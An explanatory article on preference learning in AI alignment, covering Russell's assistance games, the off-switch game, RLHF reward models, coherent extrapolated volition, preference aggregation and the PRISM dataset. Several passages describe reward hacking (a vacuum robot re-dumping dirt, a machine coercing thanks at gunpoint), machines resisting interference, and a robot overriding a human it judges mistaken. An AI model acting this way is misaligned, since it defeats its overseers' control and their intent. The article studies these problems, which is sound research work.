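# Whose preferences should an AI learn? The assumption that people want the same things

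## The proposal that machines should learn what people want

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. One of its leading proposals comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook. Russell argues that engineers should stop giving capable machines fixed goals. Instead, a machine should start out uncertain about what people want, learn it from what they do, and help them get it. Researchers have formalized this idea in a mathematical model called the assistance game. A closely related practical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. But people want different and often incompatible things, and much of the debate about the proposal is over whose preferences a machine should learn.

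### A machine with a fixed objective

The usual way to build an AI system is to write down an objective and let the machine find the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. It works for chess, where the rules define winning, but works badly when a designer has to write down everything that matters, because designers nearly always leave something out.

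*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes an example from Russell's textbook in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. It is working correctly, but the reward does not match what the designer wanted. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes a milder case in San Francisco, where a self-driving car programmed to avoid moving objects stalled behind something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

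The mistake that stalls a car is only a nuisance, but Russell worries that it grows more dangerous as machines grow more capable, because almost any fixed objective gives a machine reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering. This holds even for a robot with no built-in drive to survive because, as Russell has put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### Three principles, and the meaning of "preferences"

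In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three principles for building machines. First, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, so staying switched on matters only so far as it serves people. Second, the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Third, its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, interprets very broadly to include inaction, artefacts and social structures as well as choices and commands.

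Russell's slides for a Future of Life Institute conference (2017) stated the principles in terms of "human values". His book uses "preferences" instead, and *Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, reprints the passage that explains why. In ordinary speech, values are what people draw on to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value roughly means utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell means the technical sense, and prefers to say "preferences" so that nobody thinks the plan is to install a moral code chosen by the programmer. The machine is meant to predict which life each person would prefer, in principle with a separate model for every person on Earth.

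A preference is a person's judgement that one option is better than another. Russell defines human objectives as preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, describes this as a choice between films of one's whole life.

Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an option, and lotteries give the number its meaning. Suppose someone ranks a week at the sea above a week at home, and a week at home above a week in hospital. If the sea has a utility of 1 and the hospital 0, and the person is indifferent between staying at home for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the sea and a 30 per cent chance of the hospital, then home has a utility of 0.7. This only works if the person's preferences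 are consistent. According to *Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023), economists can describe behaviour as an attempt to maximise utility so long as the person's rankings obey certain constraints. For instance, the rankings must cover every pair of options, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

Behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want. Russell's example is a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that they wanted to lose. To learn preferences from behaviour, a machine also needs some account of how people make mistakes.

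### The assistance game

Before 2016, researchers already had a technique for inferring goals from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds, by trial and error, the actions that bring the most reward, while the inverse version starts from the actions and infers the reward that would explain them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it to build helpful machines. First, a robot that copied its owner's goals would want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want its owner to have coffee. Second, the technique assumes that people act as though nobody were watching, but a person who wants help will often stop to explain and demonstrate.

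"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game for two players, later called an assistance game. The players are a human and a robot, here called Harriet and Robbie after the examples in Russell's book. At the start, a random draw sets the state of the world and a quantity θ (theta), which describes what Harriet wants. Harriet knows θ, but Robbie knows only the probability of each value it might take. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and observe what the other did, and then the world changes. Both receive the same reward, and its size depends on θ. Robbie therefore gains by learning about θ and Harriet gains by teaching Robbie, though nobody has programmed either of them to do so.

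An example from the same paper shows how this works. Harriet wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Harriet goes first and can make two items. Robbie goes second and can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose Harriet makes two staples if θ is below one third, one of each if it is between one third and two thirds, and two paperclips if it is higher. Robbie initially knows nothing about θ. After Robbie sees her make two staples, its estimate is spread evenly between 0 and one third, with an average of one sixth. At that average, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so Robbie makes 90 staples.

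Harriet can do better still by considering how Robbie will respond to her choice. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. Working alone, she would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02, rather than one of each, for a reward of 1. But two staples would lead Robbie to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of both, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on Robbie's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she ignored Robbie, she would do so only when θ was exactly one half.

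This kind of teaching can fail if Robbie doesn't expect it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks, and that interprets each block as if the person were building alone. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, then in some positions the person cannot stop it from completing that shape. A robot that allows for deliberate signals avoids this problem. Their solution covers a special class of games. For assistance games in general, finding the best strategy while the robot is running remains intractable, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe.

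### When asking beats acting

Most importantly, being uncertain gives Robbie a reason to check with Harriet before acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a numerical example from Russell's book. Robbie could book Harriet an expensive hotel, whose utility to her is equally likely to be any value from −40 to +60. Doing nothing is worth 0 and booking at once is worth 10 on average, so a robot with only those two options would book.

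If Robbie instead proposes the booking and waits, Harriet says yes only if the hotel is worth having. There is a 60 per cent chance of that, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 to her on average. If she says no, the result is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because her veto prevents the 40 per cent of bookings that would have left her worse off by 20 on average.

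Harriet's "no" could just as well be a hand on the off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than acting or shutting down, provided that Harriet chooses rationally. Write U for the utility of the action to her and E for an average over Robbie's uncertainty. Without waiting, Robbie can secure the larger of E[U] and 0. With waiting, Harriet picks the larger of U and 0 each time, and the average of those picks cannot be lower:

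E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever Robbie thinks the action might be good but might also be bad. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and if it thinks Harriet might choose wrongly, it does better by overriding her.

Uncertainty has this effect only while Robbie can still get more evidence. If it could learn nothing more, it might as well pursue the average of its guesses as a fixed objective, and the old problem would return. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* gives the example of a machine whose reward is the owner saying "thank you". A powerful enough machine could force the owner to say it at gunpoint. Robbie treats thanks only as evidence that the task went well, which forced thanks don't provide.

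Waiting can be only slightly better than booking outright. If the hotel's utility runs from −10 to +90, booking outright is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Robbie might mishear the answer. With these numbers, booking outright is better if the chance of mistaking a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, is more than 1 in 82. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the switch at all. For example, they say a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

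Questions also take up people's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to agents built on language models. The agent keeps a list of guesses about what the user means, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. A language model played the users, so the figures are only weak evidence about real people. The paper also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they used more reasoning effort.

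### From choices to a reward model

RLHF avoids most of the planning that makes assistance games hard. Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and said which was better. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour, and the program then learned by trial and error to score highly. From 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which a reward is hard to write by hand.

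With language models, people compare two answers to the same question instead of clips. Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current version dates from November 2026. Engineers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's choices between answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and engineers adjust the language model towards the answers that score well. Lambert writes that RLHF is now just one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, and that it deals largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

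Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If u(x) and u(y) are the utilities of two options, the chance that a person chooses x over y is

1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(x) − u(y))))

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the utilities, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The number b measures how reliably choices follow that gap. If x is better by 1, the person picks at random when b is 0. The chance of choosing x is about 73 per cent when b is 1 and about 95 per cent when b is 3, and it approaches certainty as b grows without limit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the same quantity a "rationality" parameter. The formula is one answer to the problem of the losing chess move, because it allows for mistakes but makes larger ones less likely. *The Off-Switch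 Game* uses the formula too, to model a Harriet who sometimes errs, but its parameter β is 1/b, so a β of 0 means perfect rationality.

Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. If people choose one answer over another 75 times in 100, and b is 1, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.1. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling every score and halving b would also leave them unchanged, so practitioners usually fix b at 1 and adjust only the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

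Christiano and colleagues presented their method as an instance of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. In their experiments, people kept comparing clips while the program trained. When people made comparisons only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. In the basic method for training language models, people make their choices before the optimisation, and the model trains against a score that stands in for their judgments.

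Both methods were first described in terms of one person. The 2016 definition of the assistance game has a single "human or principal" (a principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts) and a single θ for that human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves a group with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. Christiano and colleagues likewise describe "a human overseer" whose preferences the program should satisfy. In practice, contractors made most of the comparisons, and the database recorded each pair of clips and the choice between them, but not the name of the person who chose.

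## What the shared-preferences assumption says and who makes it

The shared-preferences assumption is that people have a single set of wants that a machine could learn and serve. A machine that serves one person can take that person's preferences as its target, but most AI systems serve or affect many people, and it is less obvious that they all share one set of wants. Critics often accuse alignment researchers of making this assumption, which the researchers often deny.

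The shared-preferences assumption covers at least four claims. People might want the same things. They might differ only because some of them are mistaken. They might differ now but agree after enough reflection. Or they might continue to differ, but some rule could combine their preferences into one ranking. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

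### The claim that people want the same things

Under the shared-preferences assumption, if one person prefers one complete future to another, everyone else does too. A single ranking would therefore describe all of humanity's preferences, and a machine could learn it by watching anyone.

*Human Compatible* gives the example of a robot in charge of the atmosphere. If everyone is happy with a blue sky, the robot can simply keep it blue. The assumption of shared preferences fails as soon as some people want another colour. Russell suggests that the robot would then have to look for compromises, such as an orange sky on the third Friday of each month.

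The claim is about complete futures, and people who in one sense want the same thing can rank those futures differently. Suppose everyone wants to be the all-powerful ruler of the universe, another of Russell's examples. Alice's top-ranked future is the one in which she rules, and Bob's is the one in which he rules, so at most one of them can be satisfied. Two families who want the same house are in the same position. People with very similar needs can come into conflict because of that similarity, so evidence of a common human nature does not establish the claim.

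### The claim that people differ only by mistake

A weaker claim is that everyone would rank outcomes the same way, and that people choose differently only because some of them are mistaken about which option leads to which outcome.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim for, describes a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words without helping him. If Fred's sister also wanted him to have the diamond but told him to take box B, the two would disagree only about which box it was in, and looking inside the boxes would settle the disagreement.

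Other disagreements persist even when both people have all the facts. A vegetarian and a meat-eater may know everything about a steak, including how the animal lived and how the meat tastes, and still want different dinners.

Someone who believes in moral truths could answer that one of the two is still mistaken, this time about how people ought to live. But the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, as *The Specification Trap* (2025) explains, that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty often have no common measure, and that this isn't due to ignorance or irrationality. If he was right, two well-informed people could rank mercy and justice differently without either being wrong.

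A machine that learns from behaviour has trouble distinguishing the two kinds of disagreement because it observes both Fred's request for box A and his neighbour's request for a steak as choices.

### The claim that people would agree after reflection

Knowing the facts may not be enough to make people's rankings converge. On this version of the assumption, they would converge if each person also had self-knowledge, considered the arguments and reflected for long enough under good conditions. Yudkowsky's essay, the best-known attempt to build an AI's goal around this idea, proposes that the AI should work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" and act on it.

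"Volition" here means what a person would want under better conditions, rather than what they decide now. To extrapolate it, the AI would model each person's mind and predict the effect of several changes. One is knowing more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. Another is thinking faster. With another week's thought, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

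The AI would also model people as more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but he is really acting out of hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count Steve's death among the things Fred wants. Finally, the AI would model people growing up further together and influencing one another, because people's views don't develop in isolation.

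Yudkowsky names three ways these predictions could go wrong. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today. Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolations strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Because this is not a majority vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent.

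Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will enormously value cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand now. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. As he revised the essay, Yudkowsky came to see these rules about agreement more as features of a good world to live in than as fixed parts of the starting design.

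Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes people's preferences as likely to converge on some questions but not others. After reflection, nearly everyone might want a machine not to turn them into paperclips, but they might still disagree about the best pizza toppings. On this account, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

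The proposal needs people's reflective wishes to overlap only on some important matters. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely. Arbital takes a firmer line, arguing that if extrapolated wishes agree on nothing at all, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. That may be true, but then it is hard to see what result could count against the claim that these wishes overlap.

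People might also converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20 per cent of people might care about kindness, even after reflection. The other 80 per cent might agree to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, or might exclude the kind minority from later decisions. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility, but he refused to prevent it by writing a bill of rights into the AI, because the programmers would then be deciding for everybody. His proposed safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and stop it but could not edit it.

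Yudkowsky argued against extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone their own wish. A collective process could later choose to hand control to individuals, whereas individuals acting separately could never change the rules for how their wishes interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. The programmers would also have to decide who counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby's own psychology, for example, may contain no wish to grow into a human adult.

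Any process of this kind also needs a way to handle people who still disagree at the end of it, and in 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page about how badly that can go. The problem came from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if the talks fail, a person picked at random takes control. Suppose also that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that the other 99 per cent all want the same heaven, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Count heaven as 1 and an empty future as 0. For the 99 per cent, failed talks are then worth

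0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand the whole future in return for not doing harm, and the others would be better off accepting. The note concludes that nobody should start the bargaining from a random dictator. It adds that human researchers at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try to extrapolate humanity's volition anyway.

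### The claim that different wants combine into one ranking

The remaining claim is that people want different things and will continue to, but there is a rule that turns all their preferences into one ranking, and a machine should do whatever ranks highest. Applying such a rule is called aggregation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies this as one of four theses that run through alignment research: an AI with several principals should "maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences". The paper separately states the thesis that an AI with one principal should satisfy that person's preferences. Someone can consistently accept the thesis about one person and reject the one about many.

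A shared thermostat is an easy case. Three housemates prefer 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and each loses one unit of utility for every degree away from their favourite. Their total loss is smallest at 20 degrees, where it is 4 units. A majority also prefers 20 to each alternative. Adding up utilities and voting give the same answer, so the housemates have little reason to argue about which rule to use.

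Ordering one pizza can be harder. Suppose the housemates rank the toppings like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | onion | pineapple | mushroom |
| Ben | pineapple | mushroom | onion |
| Cleo | mushroom | onion | pineapple |

Two of the three housemates prefer onion to pineapple, two prefer pineapple to mushroom, and two prefer mushroom to onion. These majority preferences form a cycle, so voting produces no ranking, even though each housemate's own preferences are consistent. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the general point that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a coherent collective will.

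Other rules would break the circle. The machine could add up how much each person likes each topping, or it could always do what Ana wants. Always obeying Ana produces a complete and consistent ranking, but gives Ben and Cleo no reason to accept it. It is therefore easy to find a rule that yields one ranking, but hard to show that the people who lose under it should go along with it. Berlin's view that some values have no common measure makes this even harder. *The Specification Trap* argues that if this view is right, giving those values weights and adding them up only hides the conflict.

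### The critics' argument

The critics' case can be set out in four steps:

1. A machine that acts for people needs a target, meaning some way to tell which actions are better.
2. People want incompatible things.
3. No single ranking is right for all of them.
4. So whichever ranking the machine uses, it serves some people at the expense of others.

An engineer might try to avoid the first step by keeping several rankings and discarding only the options that are worse for everybody. This usually leaves more than one option. *The Specification Trap* points out that the machine must still pick one of them. It can weight the rankings after all, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which becomes impractical when there are many decisions. Doing nothing also favours some people over others. If a robot leaves the sky blue because people disagree about its colour, the people who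 like blue get what they wanted.

The second step is a factual claim, and surveys and experiments can measure how much people differ in what they want from AI. But critics have also argued that researchers' language hides the conflict. Heather Roff, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2017 after a conference on beneficial AI, noticed that "human values" was being used in two senses. Russell had written of the values of the human race, but when Roff pressed people in the field about what they meant, they typically answered "the user's values". Those are very different goals, and a machine could achieve either one without the other.

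Roff imagines an app designed to be its user's best friend. It infers that the user is stressed and clears all their meetings, including the ones they need to attend. That would be irritating, but it would be much worse if the user hated other people and the app learned to serve that hatred. The app must therefore be able to refuse some requests. Roff argues that this changes the project, because the designers now have to ask what is good for people in general and decide whose preferences to include and whose to leave out. Roff considers that a moral and political choice. A reader replied under the post that most people care about others, so an accurate model of one user would already include some concern for the community. This is a fair point about most users, but an accurate model would not protect others from a user who hates people.

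Many systems serve more than one user but far fewer people than all of humanity. A home robot might answer to two parents, a teenager and a grandfather with dementia. Telling its designers to align it with "the user" doesn't settle whether it should give the grandfather his car keys. Training it on the family's feedback doesn't settle this either, because the designers still have to decide whose feedback counts.

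Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, made a broader version of the argument in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* in 2024. He wrote that there is no universal agreement on one idea of the good life, or on the values and rights that go with it. OpenAI's early mission statement described AI as an extension of individual human wills, while China's internet regulator required generative AI to embody "core socialist values". Gardels traced this contrast to a Western tradition of the sovereign individual and an East Asian one of the person embedded in a community. Even within the West, French and American values differ in subtle but important ways, according to Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French AI company Mistral.

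Gardels admits to simplifying. A more serious weakness is that the examples come from companies, a regulator and an entrepreneur, and a government's rules for chatbots are poor evidence of what its citizens prefer. The examples do show that powerful institutions want AI systems to behave in incompatible ways.

The third step is the most open to dispute, because "right for all of them" has two meanings. If it means that the ranking matches what each person wants, the step is true whenever people's rankings differ, as Ana's and Ben's pizza rankings do. But if it means that each person could accept the ranking as a fair way to decide, the step does not follow from disagreement. People whose candidate loses an election usually still want the winner to take office. The critics' argument shows that some people will not get the ranking they want, but to show that those people have been wronged,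 it would need a further argument about which ways of deciding are fair.

### Russell's reply: billions of models

Russell replied to Gardels, who published the exchange. According to Gardels, Russell knew of nobody working on alignment who believed there was a single universal set of values to put into machines.

This reply relies on a distinction between learning a preference and adopting it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a robot in a vegetarian household. The robot learns to predict what the family wants to eat, so it doesn't cook meat for them, but it doesn't become a vegetarian itself. If the meat-eaters next door borrow it for a dinner party and its owner agrees, it will cook meat for them. Russell compares the robot to a chef who learns to cook different dishes for different customers, and to a car company that makes left-hand-drive cars for the United States and right-hand-drive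 cars for Britain.

Learning a separate model of each person's preferences would require eight billion models. Russell thinks this is more feasible than it sounds because machines can easily share what they learn and people's preferences have a great deal in common. He uses this similarity as a first guess, which evidence about a particular person can overturn. For example, a new robot in Berkeley, California, might start with predictions based on Americans in general. Once other robots have encountered members of the local Green Party, it can predict that the next Green household is more likely to recycle and avoid meat. If that household turns out to have very different preferences, the robot can revise its predictions.

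Russell then told Gardels that even a simple utilitarian machine, which maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, would respect the plurality Gardels wanted. If an action affected only Chinese people, the machine's choice would reflect their supposedly communitarian values, and if it affected only Americans, their supposed individualism. If it affected both, whoever made the decision would have to make trade-offs, whether that was an AI, the United Nations, Microsoft or God.

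This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Russell wants to impose one way of life. It works best where each person can have a different outcome, as with dinners and cars. Where one action affects many people at once, Russell grants that some will lose out and adds that AI did not create the problem.

But the billions of models don't determine how to make the trade-off. Suppose a town has one public square and 100 residents. Sixty want a music festival there, and each would gain 1 unit of utility from it. Forty want quiet, and each would gain 2 units from that. A machine with a perfect model of each resident would choose quiet if it added up everyone's utilities with equal weight, because 80 is more than 60. It would choose the festival if it counted how many people wanted each option, or if it gave the quiet-lovers' utilities half weight, since they would then total only 40. The models are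 the same in each case, so the weights have to come from somewhere else. Equal weights are a choice too, although utilitarians have long argued that they are the right one.

Russell's own reply goes beyond adding up utilities. If someone has a deeply held religious belief that requires killing you, Russell says, we would hold that your right to life wins "every time". Adding up utilities would usually give the same answer, since dying is such a large loss, but enough believers with strong enough preferences could outweigh one victim. Russell's slides for a Future of Life Institute (2019) conference similarly propose giving zero weight to preferences rooted in sadism, pride or envy. Many people would welcome such limits, but they are still judgments about which preferences count, and the machine would not have learned them by predicting what each person prefers.

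Another reply is that disagreement matters less than the critics suppose, because some improvements would please almost everyone. A doctor doesn't need a theory of the good life to treat a cancer patient who wants to live. Arbital argues that even if there is no perfect way to help everybody, a machine could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like. Russell argues that the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma, and that machines could settle most real dilemmas wrongly without destroying humanity.

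This is a strong reason to work on preventing the worst outcomes before people agree on the best ones, but it applies to less of what AI systems do from day to day. People who all want a cure for cancer can disagree about which cancers to study first, who should pay, and whether to experiment on animals. A machine developing the cure has to act on some answer to each of these questions.

### What Russell holds and what pooled training assumes

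Russell rejects the claim that people want the same things. He does not treat their differences as mistakes about a common answer, since the machine is not supposed to look for one correct value system. He thinks people make mistakes when they depart from their own deeper preferences. His proposal does not rely on people coming to agree after reflection, and the machine's model of each person's preferences can remain different from its models of everyone else's.

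Russell does accept, with reservations, that different wants can be combined. *Human Compatible* calls giving equal weight to everyone's preferences a "plausible" answer, then discusses the difficulties at length. In a talk at Oxford in February 2025, according to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell was still asking whether AI systems should attend to the preferences of their designer, their user, everybody, or some weighted mixture, and how much the preferences of future generations should count.

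Ordinary RLHF makes a stronger assumption than Russell does. Engineers commonly pool many people's choices and fit one reward model to them, as if a single person had made them all. The Bradley–Terry model then has only one utility for each answer and treats any departure from those utilities as chance. If 75 out of 100 choices favour answer A over answer B, every person might lean towards A and pick it three times in four, or three quarters of the people might always want A and the rest always want B. The pooled model fits the same gap between the two utilities in both cases. In the second case, it therefore treats the minority's choices as chance errors by people who share the majority's preference for A.

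Taken literally, pooling people's preferences assumes that any differences between them are mistakes. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) says the usual target of alignment is people's average preferences, and objects that this is often considered democratic even though it hides legitimate differences.

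Engineers can use the method without believing that everyone has the same preferences. They may treat the pooled score as a convenient average across people who disagree. They are then assuming that different preferences can be combined into one ranking, and they leave the rule for combining them to the fitting procedure.

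## How people's wants for AI differ, and by how much

Pooling people's choices treats a minority's choices as random errors. How much this matters depends on why people chose differently. Two people who pick different answers may just have different tastes, or they may have a disagreement that no rewording of the answer could settle.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Differences of taste are the easiest to deal with. One person likes long replies with headings and tables, while another wants two plain sentences. Neither is mistaken, and a chatbot can write a different reply for each. The same is true of some differences that matter much more. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine people telling a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing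 takes time. Everyone can have what they want as long as each person reads only their own reply.

People may also disagree about facts, and evidence should settle those disagreements. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes someone who asked a chatbot about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered its accurate replies propaganda. The chatbot could end the complaint by agreeing with this person. But they would still be wrong, and if they avoided vaccination because of their mistake, other people might catch the disease.

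People sometimes seem to disagree because they use one word for different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and practical enough to act on to a third. These three people could describe an answer in the same way and still rate its helpfulness differently. If researchers asked them how informative it was, they might well agree. Giving each person a separate answer would also work, provided the AI had learned what each of them meant by "helpful".

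Moral convictions are harder to satisfy person by person, because they are often about what other people should do. A vegetarian who wants vegetarian recipes can have them whatever the neighbours eat. But one person in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data told AI not to help terrorists, and a chatbot that refused only in that person's own conversations would not meet the request. Another person was frustrated when a chatbot refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Giving each person different answers cannot satisfy both those who want stricter rules for everyone and those who want looser ones.

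Finally, people can compete for the same thing, like the two families who want the same house. If two patients ask a clinic's booking assistant for the last appointment on Friday, the assistant can write to each in the style they like, but it can give the appointment to only one of them.

A single argument can involve several of these disagreements. People who argue about a chatbot's safety rules may disagree about how often its answers lead to harm, what counts as harm, and how much risk is worth accepting for free speech.

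### Enjoying an answer and judging it

Most feedback data record which answer a person chose but not why, which makes these disagreements hard to tell apart. A person can choose an answer because they would enjoy reading it, or because it better meets a standard someone asked them to apply.

Suppose one answer is warm and flattering but contains a mistake, and another is dry and accurate. Maya picks the flattering answer because she would enjoy it more. Tom picks the accurate one because he thinks his job is to check for mistakes. They might both enjoy the flattering answer more and consider it less accurate, but a reward model fitted to their choices would still get one vote for each answer, as if they disagreed.

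Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who compare answers. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They can provide evidence about facts or about what their community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, helping to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. The role determines what a disagreement means. An annotator who is standing in for the designers and disagrees with them has made a mistake, but if the aim is to find out what a community thinks, disagreement among annotators is part of the answer.

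The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and when hiring annotators they favoured applicants whose judgements matched theirs. Researchers at Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

Coyne argues that instructions often leave annotators' role unclear. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could judge by company policy, their community's standards or their own. Vague instructions make disagreement look larger than it is, while selecting annotators who agree with the designers makes it look smaller. It is therefore hard to tell from an ordinary training dataset how much the public disagrees.

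### The PRISM dataset

To study how people differ, researchers need to know who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 paid online participants, born in 75 countries, and collected their ratings in November and December 2023. The sample included groups chosen to match the populations of Britain and the United States. Everyone spoke English, and the sample as a whole leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

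Participants first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI. Most then held six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to them, and two were about something controversial. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the same message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the model they rated highest.

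The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what made an answer good, so the ratings are closer to personal preferences than to judgments against a set standard, though some participants may have applied standards of their own.

Participants in the survey broadly agreed that AI responses should be factual, well written and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided about whether an AI should reflect their own values or culture. The average rating for that was 54, with answers spread widely across the scale.

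Even the most popular model in the American sample would be a participant's first choice out of four only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The ranking also depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants from the United States, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among participants from Africa.

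These figures are not enough to show that people have different lasting preferences. Participants asked about different things, and random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. Ghafouri and colleagues also found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same PRISM participant had rated both. In 136 of these pairs, about one in five, the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

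One participant saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100. This person probably had no real preference about the greeting. Other changes in ratings made more sense. Someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive.

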